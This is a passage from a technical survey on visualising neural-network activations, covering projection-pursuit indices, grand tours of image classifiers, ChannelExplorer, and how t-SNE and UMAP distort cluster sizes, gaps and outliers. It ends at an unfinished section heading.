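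The holes and central-mass indices both depend on how many dots lie near the centre of the view. Let r be the distance of a dot from the centre after sphering, and let m be the average of exp(−r²/2) over all dots. For a flat view,

holes = (1 − m) / (1 − e⁻¹),  central mass = (m − e⁻¹) / (1 − e⁻¹)

The two always add up to 1, so the best view for one is the worst for the other. The table gives their values for four idealised views.

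| View | Holes | Central mass |
|---|---|---|
| A ring with an empty centre | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two equal, narrow vertical bands | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A bell-shaped cloud | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 90% of dots at the centre, 10% far away in a ring | 0.16 | 0.84 |

A search for holes therefore tends to find separate clusters, and a search for central mass tends to find outliers. Zhang and colleagues note that both indices are smooth for most datasets but respond only to large patterns.

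A class-separation index uses labels as well as positions. The most common one comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for telling labelled groups apart. If W is the scatter of the dots around their own class means and B is the scatter of the class means around the overall mean, the index is

1 − det(W) / det(W + B)

where det is the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix. With the slices as classes, the index is 1 for the edge-on view and 0 for the face-on view that PCA selects. However, it depends on the class means. If one class forms a ring around another, the means coincide and the index is 0, though anyone looking at the picture would see the pattern at once.

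Indices that don't use labels can also miss structure. If a share q of the inputs forms one tight cluster and the rest forms another, the kurtosis is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3. An even split gives 1, and a split of 1% to 99% gives 98. At about 21% to 79%, the kurtosis is exactly 3, the same as for a bell curve, so neither a search for low kurtosis nor a search for high kurtosis would pick out a direction that perfectly separates two clusters of these sizes.

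Choosing an index thus means making a weak hypothesis about what is interesting. Suppose a layer's activations are bell-shaped along one direction, with a variance of 9, and have a variance of 1 along two others. Along one of these two, the inputs split into two equal groups, and along the other, 1% of the inputs lie far from the rest. PCA ranks the first direction highest, minimising kurtosis finds the two groups, and maximising it finds the outliers. The analyst doesn't need to know what the groups or outliers mean, but has already decided which kind of shape to look for. A high score is not evidence that a pattern is real, because searching enough dimensions can produce striking views from pure noise.

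### Views that depart from what the analyst knows

A fixed index may also keep selecting views that show patterns the analyst already understands. Kai Puolamäki, Tijl De Bie and colleagues have developed methods that take the analyst's knowledge into account. The program keeps a background model, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst expects of the data. The program then shows the view in which the real data differ most from this model. The analyst marks what is visible there, such as a cluster, and the program updates the model and looks for the next view.

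The background model is the distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the one that assumes as little as possible beyond the means and variances that the analyst has accepted. The program then rescales the data so that they would have a variance of 1 in every direction if the model were right. One way to rate a direction with an actual variance of v is

½(v − ln v − 1)

which is zero when v is 1 and grows as v becomes either larger or smaller.

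In the bread example, suppose the model starts with a variance of 1 in every direction. The eight corners have a variance of 9 in height, 8 in width and 2 in the gap, which gives ratings of 2.90, 2.46 and 0.15. The first view shows height and width, as PCA would. Once the analyst accepts the spread in that view as known, the model includes it and both ratings drop to zero. The gap now has the highest rating, so the next view shows it.

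The analyst still needs a hypothesis, but about what is already known rather than what is interesting. The method also depends on the kind of knowledge the model can represent. A score based on variance can't detect two clusters along a direction where the variance is exactly as expected. For such cases, the researchers offer an alternative score for finding directions in which the rescaled data are not bell-shaped, but the analyst must then choose between indices again.

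### Views built from class labels

For a classifier, the labels are an obvious starting point for choosing views. Hoyt and Owen (2021) used them to construct tours for two image classifiers in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*. They found the first principal component of each class's activations, which gave ten directions for ten classes. They then used Gram–Schmidt to make each pair of directions perpendicular, so that each pair defined a view, and the tour moved through a planned sequence of these views.

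One of the networks classifies the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Hoyt and Owen planned a "mechanical" tour for the vehicles, with views for plane and truck, car and truck, car and ship, and plane and ship. They compared it with a tour through random views of the space that the ten directions span. In a late layer, the random tour showed ten comet-like shapes pointing away from a common core, but it was hard to tell how the classes related to one another. The planned tour showed more of these relationships, such as truck points curving towards the cars where the two classes met, and trucks and planes forming comets at right angles.

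Hoyt and Owen concluded that planned tours worked much better than random ones. They had designed the tours and knew the classes, and they relied on their own judgement rather than on independent viewers. Their random tour also used the labels, since it stayed within the ten class directions. A grand tour of the full layer would have had far more views to cover.

Labels aren't always necessary for finding the view that separates two groups. Radojicic and colleagues prove that, for data consisting of two bell-shaped groups with the same spread, optimising kurtosis finds the same direction that linear discriminant analysis finds using the labels. The result depends on the data having this form, which the activations of a network with ten classes generally don't. A class-based tour works in such cases, but it only shows views within the space that the class directions span. In a layer with 512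 numbers, ten class directions leave at least 502 perpendicular directions, and the tour would never show a pattern confined to those.

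## Exploratory tasks, worked through on image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for trying these tools because every image has a correct label and the last layer has one axis per class. Most of the worked examples come from *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. Li and colleagues used the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of ten kinds of fashion items. They trained networks of similar design on each dataset for 99 epochs and recorded the activations for a subset of the training and test images throughout. The networks were small even for 2020, so the article is best read as an early demonstration.

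### Spotting a sudden change during training

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. The MNIST classifier's loss falls over the 99 epochs, but it nearly levels off around epochs 14 and 21 before dropping again. To find out why, an analyst can keep the projection fixed and step through the epochs, so that dots move only when the softmax activations change. The network learns eight of the digits early on, but the 1s jump to their corner of the picture only at epoch 14, and the 7s to theirs at epoch 21.

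The analyst doesn't need a particular angle to see this jump, largely because there are only ten digits. Two corners of the softmax space are √2, or about 1.41, apart. A random view typically shrinks a movement to √(2/p) of its length, the same factor as for an axis handle, which is 45% for ten outputs. The share of views that shrink it to less than a tenth of its length is 1 − 0.99^((p − 2)/2), or about 4% for ten outputs. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, and for a classifier with that many outputs the share is 99%.

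Li and colleagues also plot the loss for each digit, which shows the same two drops. An engineer who noticed the flat stretches might well plot those ten curves routinely, so the tour probably saves a step here. Neither method explains why the network learned to recognize 1 and 7 so late.

### Matching changes in the picture to changes in the data

The same event is much harder to see in a nonlinear map. Li and colleagues drew the epochs around the jumps with t-SNE, UMAP and Dynamic t-SNE, a variant that discourages dots from moving between epochs. In the UMAP pictures, the 1s form a clump at the bottom at epoch 13 and a tentacle shape at epoch 14, but all the other dots move as well. The network starts to settle at epoch 30, but the t-SNE and UMAP pictures still look quite different from one epoch to the next, up to epoch 99.

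The article explains the difference by the principle of data-visual correspondence, which requires small changes in the data to cause small changes in the picture, and large ones large. It comes from Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*. They write α for a change to the data, ω for a change to the picture, r₁ and r₂ for two ways of storing the data in a computer, and v for the method of drawing. A good design satisfies

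v(r₂(α(x))) = ω(v(r₁(x)))

with an ω that matches α. In other words, a viewer should be able to tell from the change in the picture what kind of change happened in the data. Kindlmann and Scheidegger name four ways to fail, and each has a counterpart in pictures of activations.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbler | An important change in the data isn't clear in the picture | The 1s jump to their corner and every dot in the map moves |
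| Misleader | An obvious change in the picture comes from an unimportant change in the data | The map looks different at epochs 30 and 31, though the network has begun to settle |
| Confuser | The data change and the picture doesn't | Activations move at right angles to the view |
| Hallucinator | The picture changes although only the way of storing the data has changed | The same activations, written with all signs reversed, give an upside-down cloud |

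A linear view with a fixed frame avoids the first two. If the activations change by ΔX, the dots move by ΔXF. Each dot's movement depends only on the change in its own activation and can never exceed that change, so a large movement on the screen always means a large change in the network.

The network can change without the dots moving, because a fixed frame hides every change perpendicular to its two columns. A moving tour reveals these changes one after another, but then the dots move both because the view is turning and because the network is training. It is safer to alternate between stepping through the epochs with the view fixed and turning the view at a single epoch.

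### Finding which classes the network confuses

To find out which kinds of Fashion-MNIST item the network mixes up, Li and colleagues used triangular views with one class at each corner. In the largest triangle that a valid frame allows, the corners are 0.82 from the centre and the sides have their true length of 1.41. The table gives some positions in such a view, with the other seven handles at the centre.

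| Network's answer | Position | Place in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaker 100% | (0, 0.82) | Top corner |
| Sandal 50%, sneaker 50% | (−0.35, 0.20) | Middle of the left edge |
| Sandal, sneaker and ankle boot 33% each | (0, 0) | Centre |
| Dress 100% | (0, 0) | Centre |
| Sneaker 50%, dress 50% | (0, 0.41) | Inside |

Dots along an edge therefore indicate confusion between two classes, and dots in the middle can indicate confusion among three. At the end of training, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots form a triangle that is almost empty inside. Many dots lie between sandals and sneakers and between sneakers and ankle boots, but few lie between sandals and ankle boots. At epochs 5 and 10, dots also lie near the centre, so the network went through a stage of confusing all three classes. UMAP isolates the three kinds of shoe but shows no difference between that stage and the end of training.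 t-SNE splits the classes into separate pieces, which Li and colleagues think may be due to poorly chosen settings.

Pullovers, coats and shirts fill their triangle, including the interior, and the article calls this a true three-way confusion. The last two rows of the table are a reason for some caution, because the network also confuses shirts with T-shirts. If the T-shirt handle is at the centre, a shirt that the network takes for a T-shirt also lands there. Dragging the T-shirt handle away would separate the two cases, since dots with a large T-shirt score would move with it and genuine three-way confusions would stay behind.

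A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network assigns images of one class to another, would also have revealed these pairs. But it records only the network's top choice for each image, so it can't show whether a triangle is empty or filled. In CIFAR-10, the network mainly confuses cats with dogs and airplanes with ships. The patterns are less tidy there because the network gets many more images wrong.

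### Comparing training images with test images

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Analysts usually check for this by comparing the loss on the training and test sets. With a linear view, they can also apply the same frame to both sets and compare the point clouds directly, since the frame doesn't depend on the data.

Before training, each classifier gives every image a probability of about 10% for each class, so all the dots sit together at the centre. In the MNIST classifier, the training and test images then follow similar paths straight to the correct corners, and all classes are stable after about 50 epochs. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, most training images settle at their corners while test images keep oscillating between classes. By epoch 99, the colours, which show the true classes, are visibly more mixed among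 the test images than among the training images.

Loss curves alone would have been enough to diagnose the overfitting, but the view also shows how individual images behave. A steady loss could come from the network misclassifying the same test images at every epoch or different ones from epoch to epoch, and these call for different remedies.

### Tracing a separation back through the layers

The softmax comes last in the network, so an analyst who sees a pattern there may want to find the layer where it first appeared. Most layers multiply the activation x by a matrix of weights A and then apply a simple nonlinear step, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An obvious way to animate the multiplication is to keep the frame fixed and move each dot in a straight line from x to xA.

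Li and colleagues show what can go wrong with a layer of two numbers whose matrix reverses both signs, so that A has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1). After a fraction t of the slide, the activation x has reached

(1 − t)x + t(−x) = (1 − 2t)x

The layer only turns the cloud by 180°, which leaves all the distances between dots unchanged. But halfway through the transition, every dot is at the origin, and the cloud then grows back upside down.

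Their solution is to align the two layers with the singular value decomposition, which also supplies the geodesic path between two frames. Since A = UΣVᵀ, with U and V again only rotating or reflecting, the next layer receives

xA = xUΣVᵀ

A tour already turns the cloud through every angle, so an extra rotation doesn't change which views exist. The program can therefore show xU instead of x, and xUΣ instead of xA, which leaves the scaling by Σ as the only movement between the two pictures. For layers of equal length, this is the same as drawing the earlier layer with the frame UG and the later one with the frame VG, where G is any valid frame.

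In the example, U and Σ leave the activations unchanged and V reverses the signs, so the aligned dots don't move. A matrix with rows (0, 2) and (−0.5, 0) turns the cloud by 90° and also stretches it, sending the activation (1, 2) to (−1, 2). In the aligned picture, the same dot moves from (1, 2) to (2, 1), so the analyst can see that the layer doubles differences along one direction and halves them along the other.

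The method assumes that rotations matter much less than scalings and nonlinear steps. This is true for the shape of the cloud, but rotations determine what the next ReLU removes. The sign reversal turns the activation (3, 1) into (−3, −1), which ReLU sends to (0, 0). Without the reversal, ReLU would leave it at (3, 1). The aligned animation shows the dot collapsing to the origin at the ReLU but hides the sign reversal that caused it.

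Li and colleagues used 500 images and the alignment to follow the three kinds of shoe in Fashion-MNIST backwards from the softmax. At the softmax, the shoes form a group separate from all the other classes, and this separation is visible as early as layer 5. It may begin earlier, since the aligned view of an earlier layer could hide a gap that another view would show.

Convolutional layers are also matrix multiplications, but the matrices are huge. Li and colleagues compute them by brute force. For a 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photograph in three colours and a layer with 16 output grids of the same size, A has 3,072 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 50 million entries. Faster ways to decompose such matrices exist. Networks whose layers branch and rejoin are harder to handle, and Li and colleagues leave them to future research.

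### Following inputs that fool the network

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues took 89 images of the digit 8 and altered them in small steps until the MNIST classifier classified them as 0. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever makes the wrong answer more likely. The network stays fixed, so the dots move only because the images change.

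In the softmax layer, the altered images travel from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0. Most go directly, but some pass close to the centre around the 25th step, when the network assigns a low probability to every digit. The images that take this detour tend to look noisier.

The layer just before the softmax gives a different impression. There, the altered images stop near the decision boundary, where the scores for 8 and 0 are equal, and form a flat sheet of their own, away from the genuine 0s. The softmax formula explains how both pictures can be right. If only 0 and 8 are in contention, the confidence in 0 is

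1 / (1 + exp(−(y₀ − y₈)))

Suppose the network scores an altered 8 five points higher for 0 than for 8, and a genuine 0 15 points higher for 0 than for 8. Its confidence that each image is a 0 is then 99.3% and 99.99997%, so the two dots are only about 0.01 apart in the softmax. In the layer before it, they are at least 10/√2, or about 7.1, apart. An analyst who looked only at the softmax would conclude that the network doesn't distinguish the altered images from real 0s.

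The finding concerns one pair of digits, one network and one kind of attack, so it may not provide a general way to detect such attacks. An attacker who knew about the gap could also keep altering the images until their scores matched those of genuine 0s.

### Larger networks, mislabelled images and class hierarchies

The later work on larger networks relies more on nonlinear maps. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) describes a tool for comparing the layers of full-sized models. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026) presents one for finding which layers separate which classes, and its main example is InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

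A convolutional layer consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network detects some feature. ChannelExplorer summarizes each grid as a single number, by default the sum of absolute values above a threshold. It then uses these numbers to place the images on a map with t-SNE. Users can also choose PCA, UMAP or multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve distances. Since such maps distort distances, the program finds clusters in the numbers before projection and outlines them on the map.

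Another display compares images without a map. For each image i, the program forms the set Sᵢ of its most active channels and calculates the Jaccard similarity between every two images:

J = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

The similarity between two sets of channels is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets are {1, 4, 7} and {1, 4, 9}, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Averaging over all the images in two classes gives a similarity between the classes. Repeatedly merging the most similar classes produces a hierarchy.

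Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues applied this to 50 ImageNet classes at a late layer. Using only activations, the program formed a hierarchy with groups of fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects. The researchers had reason to expect these groups, because they had chosen the classes to span animals, fish and man-made objects. A less expected result came from a network that judges whether a high-resolution image is genuine or artificially sharpened. It treated coral reefs much like cliffs, and orangutans much like Persian cats. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues suggest that it responds to stony and furry textures. That sounds plausible, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result, which comes from five images per class.

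To find mislabelled images, they loaded 50 pictures from the class "tiger cat", a kind of striped domestic cat. In the later layers, a small group lay far from the rest, and these pictures turned out to show tigers. The error was already known. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes finding it with a confusion matrix, which showed that another network had classified 11 "tiger cats" as tigers. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) also reports it, and traces such errors to the keyword searches used to collect ImageNet's pictures. The example shows that the tool can recover a known mistake, which is a reasonable first test.

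We learn less from it about how many mistakes the tool would miss. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found wrong labels on 12.3% of the wildlife images in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, or about six in every 50. The error rate varies widely between classes. In the class "black-footed ferret", only two of 50 images were correct, most likely because the keyword search had returned domestic ferrets. A search for outliers relies on mistakes being rare within a class, so here it would single out the two correct images, if it found anything. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, add that some class definitions overlap or are ambiguous, in which case there may be no correct label to restore.

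Users can also look for channels that contribute little with ChannelExplorer. It sorts channels by how differently they respond to the chosen classes, and many at the bottom of the list react to the borders or corners of the picture. Removing 74% of the channels in one late layer only lowered the network's score on 50,000 validation images from 0.500 to 0.498. Removing the same number at random would be a useful comparison, because a layer with so many spare channels might tolerate that almost as well.

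### What nine students did with ChannelExplorer

The paper's abstract describes an evaluation with expert users. The participants were nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning. Four were working in the field, two were studying computer science and three came from other subjects. Each had a one-hour session, led by one of the authors, with 25 images of two kinds of shark, two kinds of cat and African hunting dogs.

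All nine participants agreed that the network confused the two sharks most and the dogs least. But seven had already picked the white shark and tiger shark as easy to confuse before looking at any activations. They agreed less on which class varied most internally, with five choosing Persian cats and four white sharks. They also had to find channels that responded to the wrong things, and removing the ones they chose did no harm. This is a weak test, because about three-quarters of a layer's channels turned out to be dispensable and all the chosen ones came from the bottom half of a sorted list.

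In the most revealing task, nine students traced a confusion backwards from the output and named the layer where it became less noticeable. Their answers covered four of the network's last five blocks of layers. The 2025 preprint of *ChannelExplorer* describes these answers as widely varied and concludes that the tool cannot exactly locate a faulty layer. The 2026 version describes the same answers as a similar range of layers and presents them as evidence of stable reasoning. The earlier reading seems closer to the data. Students who work backwards from the output will tend to stop in the later layers whatever the display shows, and nobody did the task with a different tool for comparison.

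### How much the analyst already knew

All of these analysts started with more than the projected points. The table lists the assumptions behind each finding and how someone who already suspected it could have checked it without a plot.

| Finding | What the analyst supplied | Check without a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Late learning of 1 and 7 | The meaning of each axis | Loss for each digit at each epoch |
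| Two-way and three-way confusion | The meaning of each axis and three classes to compare | Count of images with three confidences above, say, 20% |
| Overfitting on CIFAR-10 | Which images were for testing | Training and test loss |
| Early separation of shoes | Class labels, and the idea of grouping three of them | A probe for shoes at every layer |
| Altered 8s near the boundary | Which images had been altered | Difference between the scores for 0 and 8 |
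| Tigers among the tiger cats | A class to inspect | List of "tiger cats" that the network calls tigers |

Li and colleagues say that they knew which classes to show when they designed the confusion views, and they set those views by hand. They also coloured the dots by true class. They demonstrate that a tour can display such patterns clearly, but they don't test whether someone without the background knowledge would have noticed them.

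Most of these patterns would still be visible if every dot were grey. The late learning of 1 and 7 would still appear as many dots moving quickly to an empty corner, and the test images that oscillate would still do so. The triangles would also remain, though the analyst could no longer tell which of the hesitant answers were wrong. The shoes would be harder to identify. The axes in layer 5 have no names, so grey dots could at most show a gap, and the analyst would have to open individual images to discover that everything on one side was footwear.

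Something close to this happened when Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues used ChannelExplorer to look at 20 images each of the ImageNet classes "ox" and "bison". Each class split into two clusters. No label distinguished the clusters, so the researchers had to look at the pictures themselves. The oxen had split into muskoxen and bulls, and the bison into those in cold surroundings and those in warm ones. These findings depended least on a prior hypothesis of all those described here, although someone still had to decide to look inside those classes.

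These clusters are also among the few that the researchers followed up. They ran the network on the whole dataset to divide both classes, corrected the division by hand and retrained the last layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000. Accuracy stayed the same. This is consistent with the clusters being real, but an arbitrary division of two classes out of 1,000 might also have barely changed overall accuracy. A stronger test would measure how well the retrained network distinguishes muskoxen from bulls in photographs not used to find the clusters.

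## Nonlinear maps, and using a tour to check them

A layer with thousands of dimensions has more linear views than anyone can watch, so many researchers start with a nonlinear map made by t-SNE or UMAP. The map shows every input in one picture, often in separate clusters, but the gaps between clusters may not exist in the activations. Moving continuously between several maps, or comparing a map with linear views of the same data, can help the analyst judge which gaps are real.

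### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE looks for an arrangement in which each dot has the same neighbours on the screen as its activation has in activation space. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, give the formulas, which amount to five steps.

1. For each activation xᵢ, give every other activation xⱼ the weight exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between them. Divide the weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities.
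2. Choose σᵢ separately for each activation so that all of them have the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, and most programs set it to 30.
3. Average the two probabilities for each pair, one from each side, and rescale so that the results pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over all pairs.
4. Place the dots on the screen and give each pair the similarity wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), where dᵢⱼ is their distance on the screen. Dividing by the sum of all similarities, Z, gives a second set of probabilities, qᵢⱼ.
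5. Move the dots in many small steps to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is zero only if the two sets agree.

At each small step, dot j attracts dot i with a strength proportional to pᵢⱼwᵢⱼdᵢⱼ and repels it with a strength proportional to wᵢⱼ²dᵢⱼ/Z. The two forces cancel when pᵢⱼ equals wᵢⱼ/Z, which is qᵢⱼ.

For most pairs, pᵢⱼ is nearly zero, and fast programs compute it only for near neighbours. Attraction therefore acts along the links of a neighbour graph, a network that joins each activation to those closest to it, while repulsion acts between all dots. Böhm and colleagues replaced the probabilities for the MNIST digits with equally strong links to the 15 nearest neighbours and got almost the same map. So the map depends mostly on which activations are neighbours and hardly at all on how far apart they are.

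### Why UMAP's clusters are tighter

UMAP also builds a neighbour graph, by default with 15 neighbours per point, and pulls linked dots together. It differs mainly in how it pushes dots apart. To save time, each time UMAP pulls a dot toward a neighbour, it pushes that dot away from only five others, chosen at random. With n points, the resulting repulsion is about 5/n of what UMAP's published formula prescribes, or about 1/14,000 for the 70,000 MNIST digits.

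Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) showed in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* that UMAP's random sampling has the same effect as fixing Z at the number of pairs divided by five, which is about 490 million for MNIST. In t-SNE, Z usually settles at between 50 and 100 times the number of points, or 3.5 to 7 million for MNIST. The forces balance when wᵢⱼ = Zpᵢⱼ, so linked dots in UMAP would need similarities about a hundred times as high as in t-SNE. A similarity can't exceed 1, so the dots crowd together as closely as they can. The white space between UMAP's clusters is therefore partly a side effect of sampling to save computing time.

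### What size, gaps and outliers can't tell you

The size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to its spread in activation space. Suppose one cluster is a copy of another with all distances multiplied by ten. Step 2 then chooses a σ ten times as large for the larger cluster, which leaves the exponents and probabilities in step 1 unchanged. The two clusters therefore come out about the same size on the map, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network represents the two classes with equal spread when their spreads differ by a factor of ten.

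The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. At a distance of 10σ, the weight in step 1 is about 2 × 10⁻²², and at 50σ it is smaller still. Both weights are too small to produce noticeable attraction, so moving a cluster from 10σ to 50σ away makes no noticeable difference to its pull. The documentation of smallvis, a program for experimenting with such maps, discusses an example with three clusters in a row, where one gap is five times the other. With 50 points per cluster, perplexities of 50 and 100 reproduce the relative distances but distort the clusters. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried reproduces the relative distances, probably because each point can find all its neighbours in its own cluster. In a cluster of 50, a point with 100 neighbours has to count some from other clusters.

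A clean gap also doesn't show that the clusters are far apart compared with their width. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The constant multiplies every weight in step 1 by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Suppose an activation has two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2. With σ = 1, their probabilities are 82% and 18%. Adding 100 to both squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The second neighbour is then only 1.5% further away than the first, but the probabilities are still 82% and 18%. Doing this to a whole dataset can turn well-separated clusters into almost equidistant points without changing the map.

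This property also helps with noise spread over many columns, because such noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If two activations have independent noise of variance 1 in each of 4,000 columns, their squared distance grows by about 8,000, give or take 180. t-SNE is largely unaffected by the common part, so it may recover clusters hidden by the noise. Bergam and colleagues found that the t-SNE map of two bell-shaped groups looked much the same in 250 dimensions as in 4,000.

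Clusters can also disappear. In one experiment, the same researchers took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. t-SNE showed two clusters before the addition and none after it, while the PCA view hardly changed. If each column has a variance of 1 and the gap between the groups is small, two points in the same group are typically 63 apart (the square root of 4,000), but each is only about 45 from the mean (the square root of 2,000). The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. In a similar test on representations from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 carefully placed points halved the map's silhouette score, which compares each article's distance to its own topic with its distance to the nearest other one. These are deliberate attacks, so they don't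 show how often real data contain such points.

Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them in. Step 1 gives every activation a full set of neighbours, however remote it is, so something always attracts its dot. Bergam and colleagues prove that for large datasets, no point in a finished t-SNE map can be farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, or 3.3 map units if the rest is narrower than one unit. The effect is stronger in practice. In a dataset of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the others.

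### Interactive maps

Interactive programs let the analyst go back from the map to the original numbers. For the Embedding Projector, Smilkov and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers at Google, who wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, see the overall shape of the data and find meaningful directions. Clicking a dot in the program lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them on the map. Because the list comes from the original space, the analyst can also use it to check the map. If the highlighted dots lie in two distant clusters, the map has separated the point from some of its nearest neighbours.

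To choose a direction, the user types two searches, and the program draws an axis through the centroids of the two sets of matching points. In a set of 35,000 common email phrases, this view showed a regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks. Someone had to think of comparing them first, so a custom axis only tests an idea the user already has. The user can also isolate a cluster and run PCA or t-SNE on it alone, which brings out differences that take up only a small part of the picture in a plot of the full dataset.

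The Activation Atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published in *Distill* in 2019, is a nonlinear map that shows pictures instead of dots. They ran a million images through an ImageNet classifier, arranged the activations on the map and divided it into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and generated an image that would produce activations similar to that average. One of the images associated with great white sharks looked like a baseball, perhaps because the red stitching resembles teeth. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark. They tested this on the network itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether the map was accurate.

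*dtour* lists the Embedding Atlas, which Ren, Hohman and colleagues introduced in 2025, among several newer programs that can draw millions of points while the user zooms, selects and recolours them. Larger samples help with rare patterns, since a group that makes up 0.01% of the inputs has one member in a sample of 10,000 and 300 in a sample of three million. But *dtour* points out that these programs show only one or two fixed maps, so the analyst can't see how a cluster depends on the mapping method.

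### From attraction to repulsion

One way to find out is to gradually change the balance between attraction and repulsion. Böhm and colleagues multiplied t-SNE's attraction by a factor called the exaggeration and found that several well-known methods correspond to different values of this factor. The table shows the results for the MNIST digits.

| Attraction multiplied by | Similar method | The digits on the map |
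|---|---|---|
| 1 | t-SNE | Ten separate clusters with little space between them |
| 4 | UMAP | Smaller clusters and wide gaps, with 4, 7 and 9 in one group and 3, 5 and 8 in another |
| 30 | ForceAtlas2, a method for drawing networks | All clusters connected, with 6 touching 5 and 0 |
| A very large number | Laplacian eigenmaps | 4, 7 and 9 on top of one another |

Strong repulsion separates clusters and preserves more of each point's nearest neighbours, while strong attraction shows gradual transitions better. No setting is neutral, so a pattern that appears at only one setting isn't credible unless something else supports it.

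dtour turns this sweep into a loop that the user can move along with the circular slider. It computes each map starting from the previous one, rotates it to match, and uses the finished maps as keyframes. The motion in between only helps the viewer follow the dots. The program joins the maps side by side, so that two maps make a dataset with four columns, and the slider performs the same move through four dimensions as in the earlier example. Halfway, each dot is at roughly 0.71 times the sum of its two positions. A dot that moves from (−4, 1) to (4, 1) is then at (0, 1.41), exactly where a dot that stays at (0, 1) in both maps also appears. The two dots coincide on the screen without being close in either map. dtour marks the in-between pictures with visual cues for this reason. The smoothness isn't data-visual correspondence either, since only the method changes and the data stay the same.

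A simpler check is to rerun the method with a different random start. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Rerunning can therefore expose an unreliable pattern, but it can't confirm that a pattern is real.

### Comparing layers and models

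UMAP Tour, Li and Scheidegger's program for comparing full-sized image networks, combines a nonlinear method with a linear tour. For each layer, it records a list of activations for each of 50,000 ImageNet images, shortens the lists by averaging neighbouring positions in the image, and uses UMAP to reduce each list to 15 numbers. A grand tour then shows the 15-dimensional result.

The extra dimensions give UMAP more room to keep neighbours together. In one layer with 40,768 numbers, its error fell sharply between two and four dimensions and levelled off after eight. Li and Scheidegger also give a geometric example, the Klein bottle, a closed surface that can't fit into three dimensions without passing through itself. UMAP tears the surface when it maps it to three dimensions but keeps it whole in four. Every three-dimensional view of the four-dimensional map, however, shows a crossing that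 doesn't exist.

UMAP handles each layer separately, so the same images may end up rotated differently. To align two layers with coordinates X and Y, the program looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

This is the sum over all images of the squared distance between the two positions. The solution again comes from a singular value decomposition, XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives Q = UVᵀ. The animation moves each dot in a straight line from its position in Y to its position in XQ. Unlike the alignment for small networks in the previous section, this method needs no weights connecting the layers, only the same images in the same order, so it also works for two different networks.

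Li and Scheidegger used it to follow images through GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The first layers arrange images by colour. Later layers group dogs and birds by the direction they face, and also group human faces, although few of the network's labels concern people. Photographs of dogs with people start near other pictures of people and gradually move into the group of dogs. Fish held by people stay separate from other fish until close to the output. This is the kind of finding exploration is meant to produce, because nobody had asked whether a person's presence affects how the network represents a fish.

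They also compared a GoogLeNet layer with one from ResNet-50, another classifier. The similarity was 0.810 on a scale where 1 means that one set of coordinates is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Dogs, food and vehicles matched well, but electronics, buildings and clothing formed a single cluster in GoogLeNet and were more dispersed in ResNet-50.

The tour is faithful only to the 15 numbers that UMAP produced, so a gap in one of its views proves that there is a gap in UMAP's output, but not necessarily in the activations. Li and Scheidegger compared their similarity scores for four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a standard measure calculated from the original activations, and found correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. That supports comparing whole layers this way, but a cluster of electronics and clothing could still be an artefact.

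### Three clusters that dtour examined

The dtour paper uses its program to check three clusters. Only the last involves representations from neural networks.

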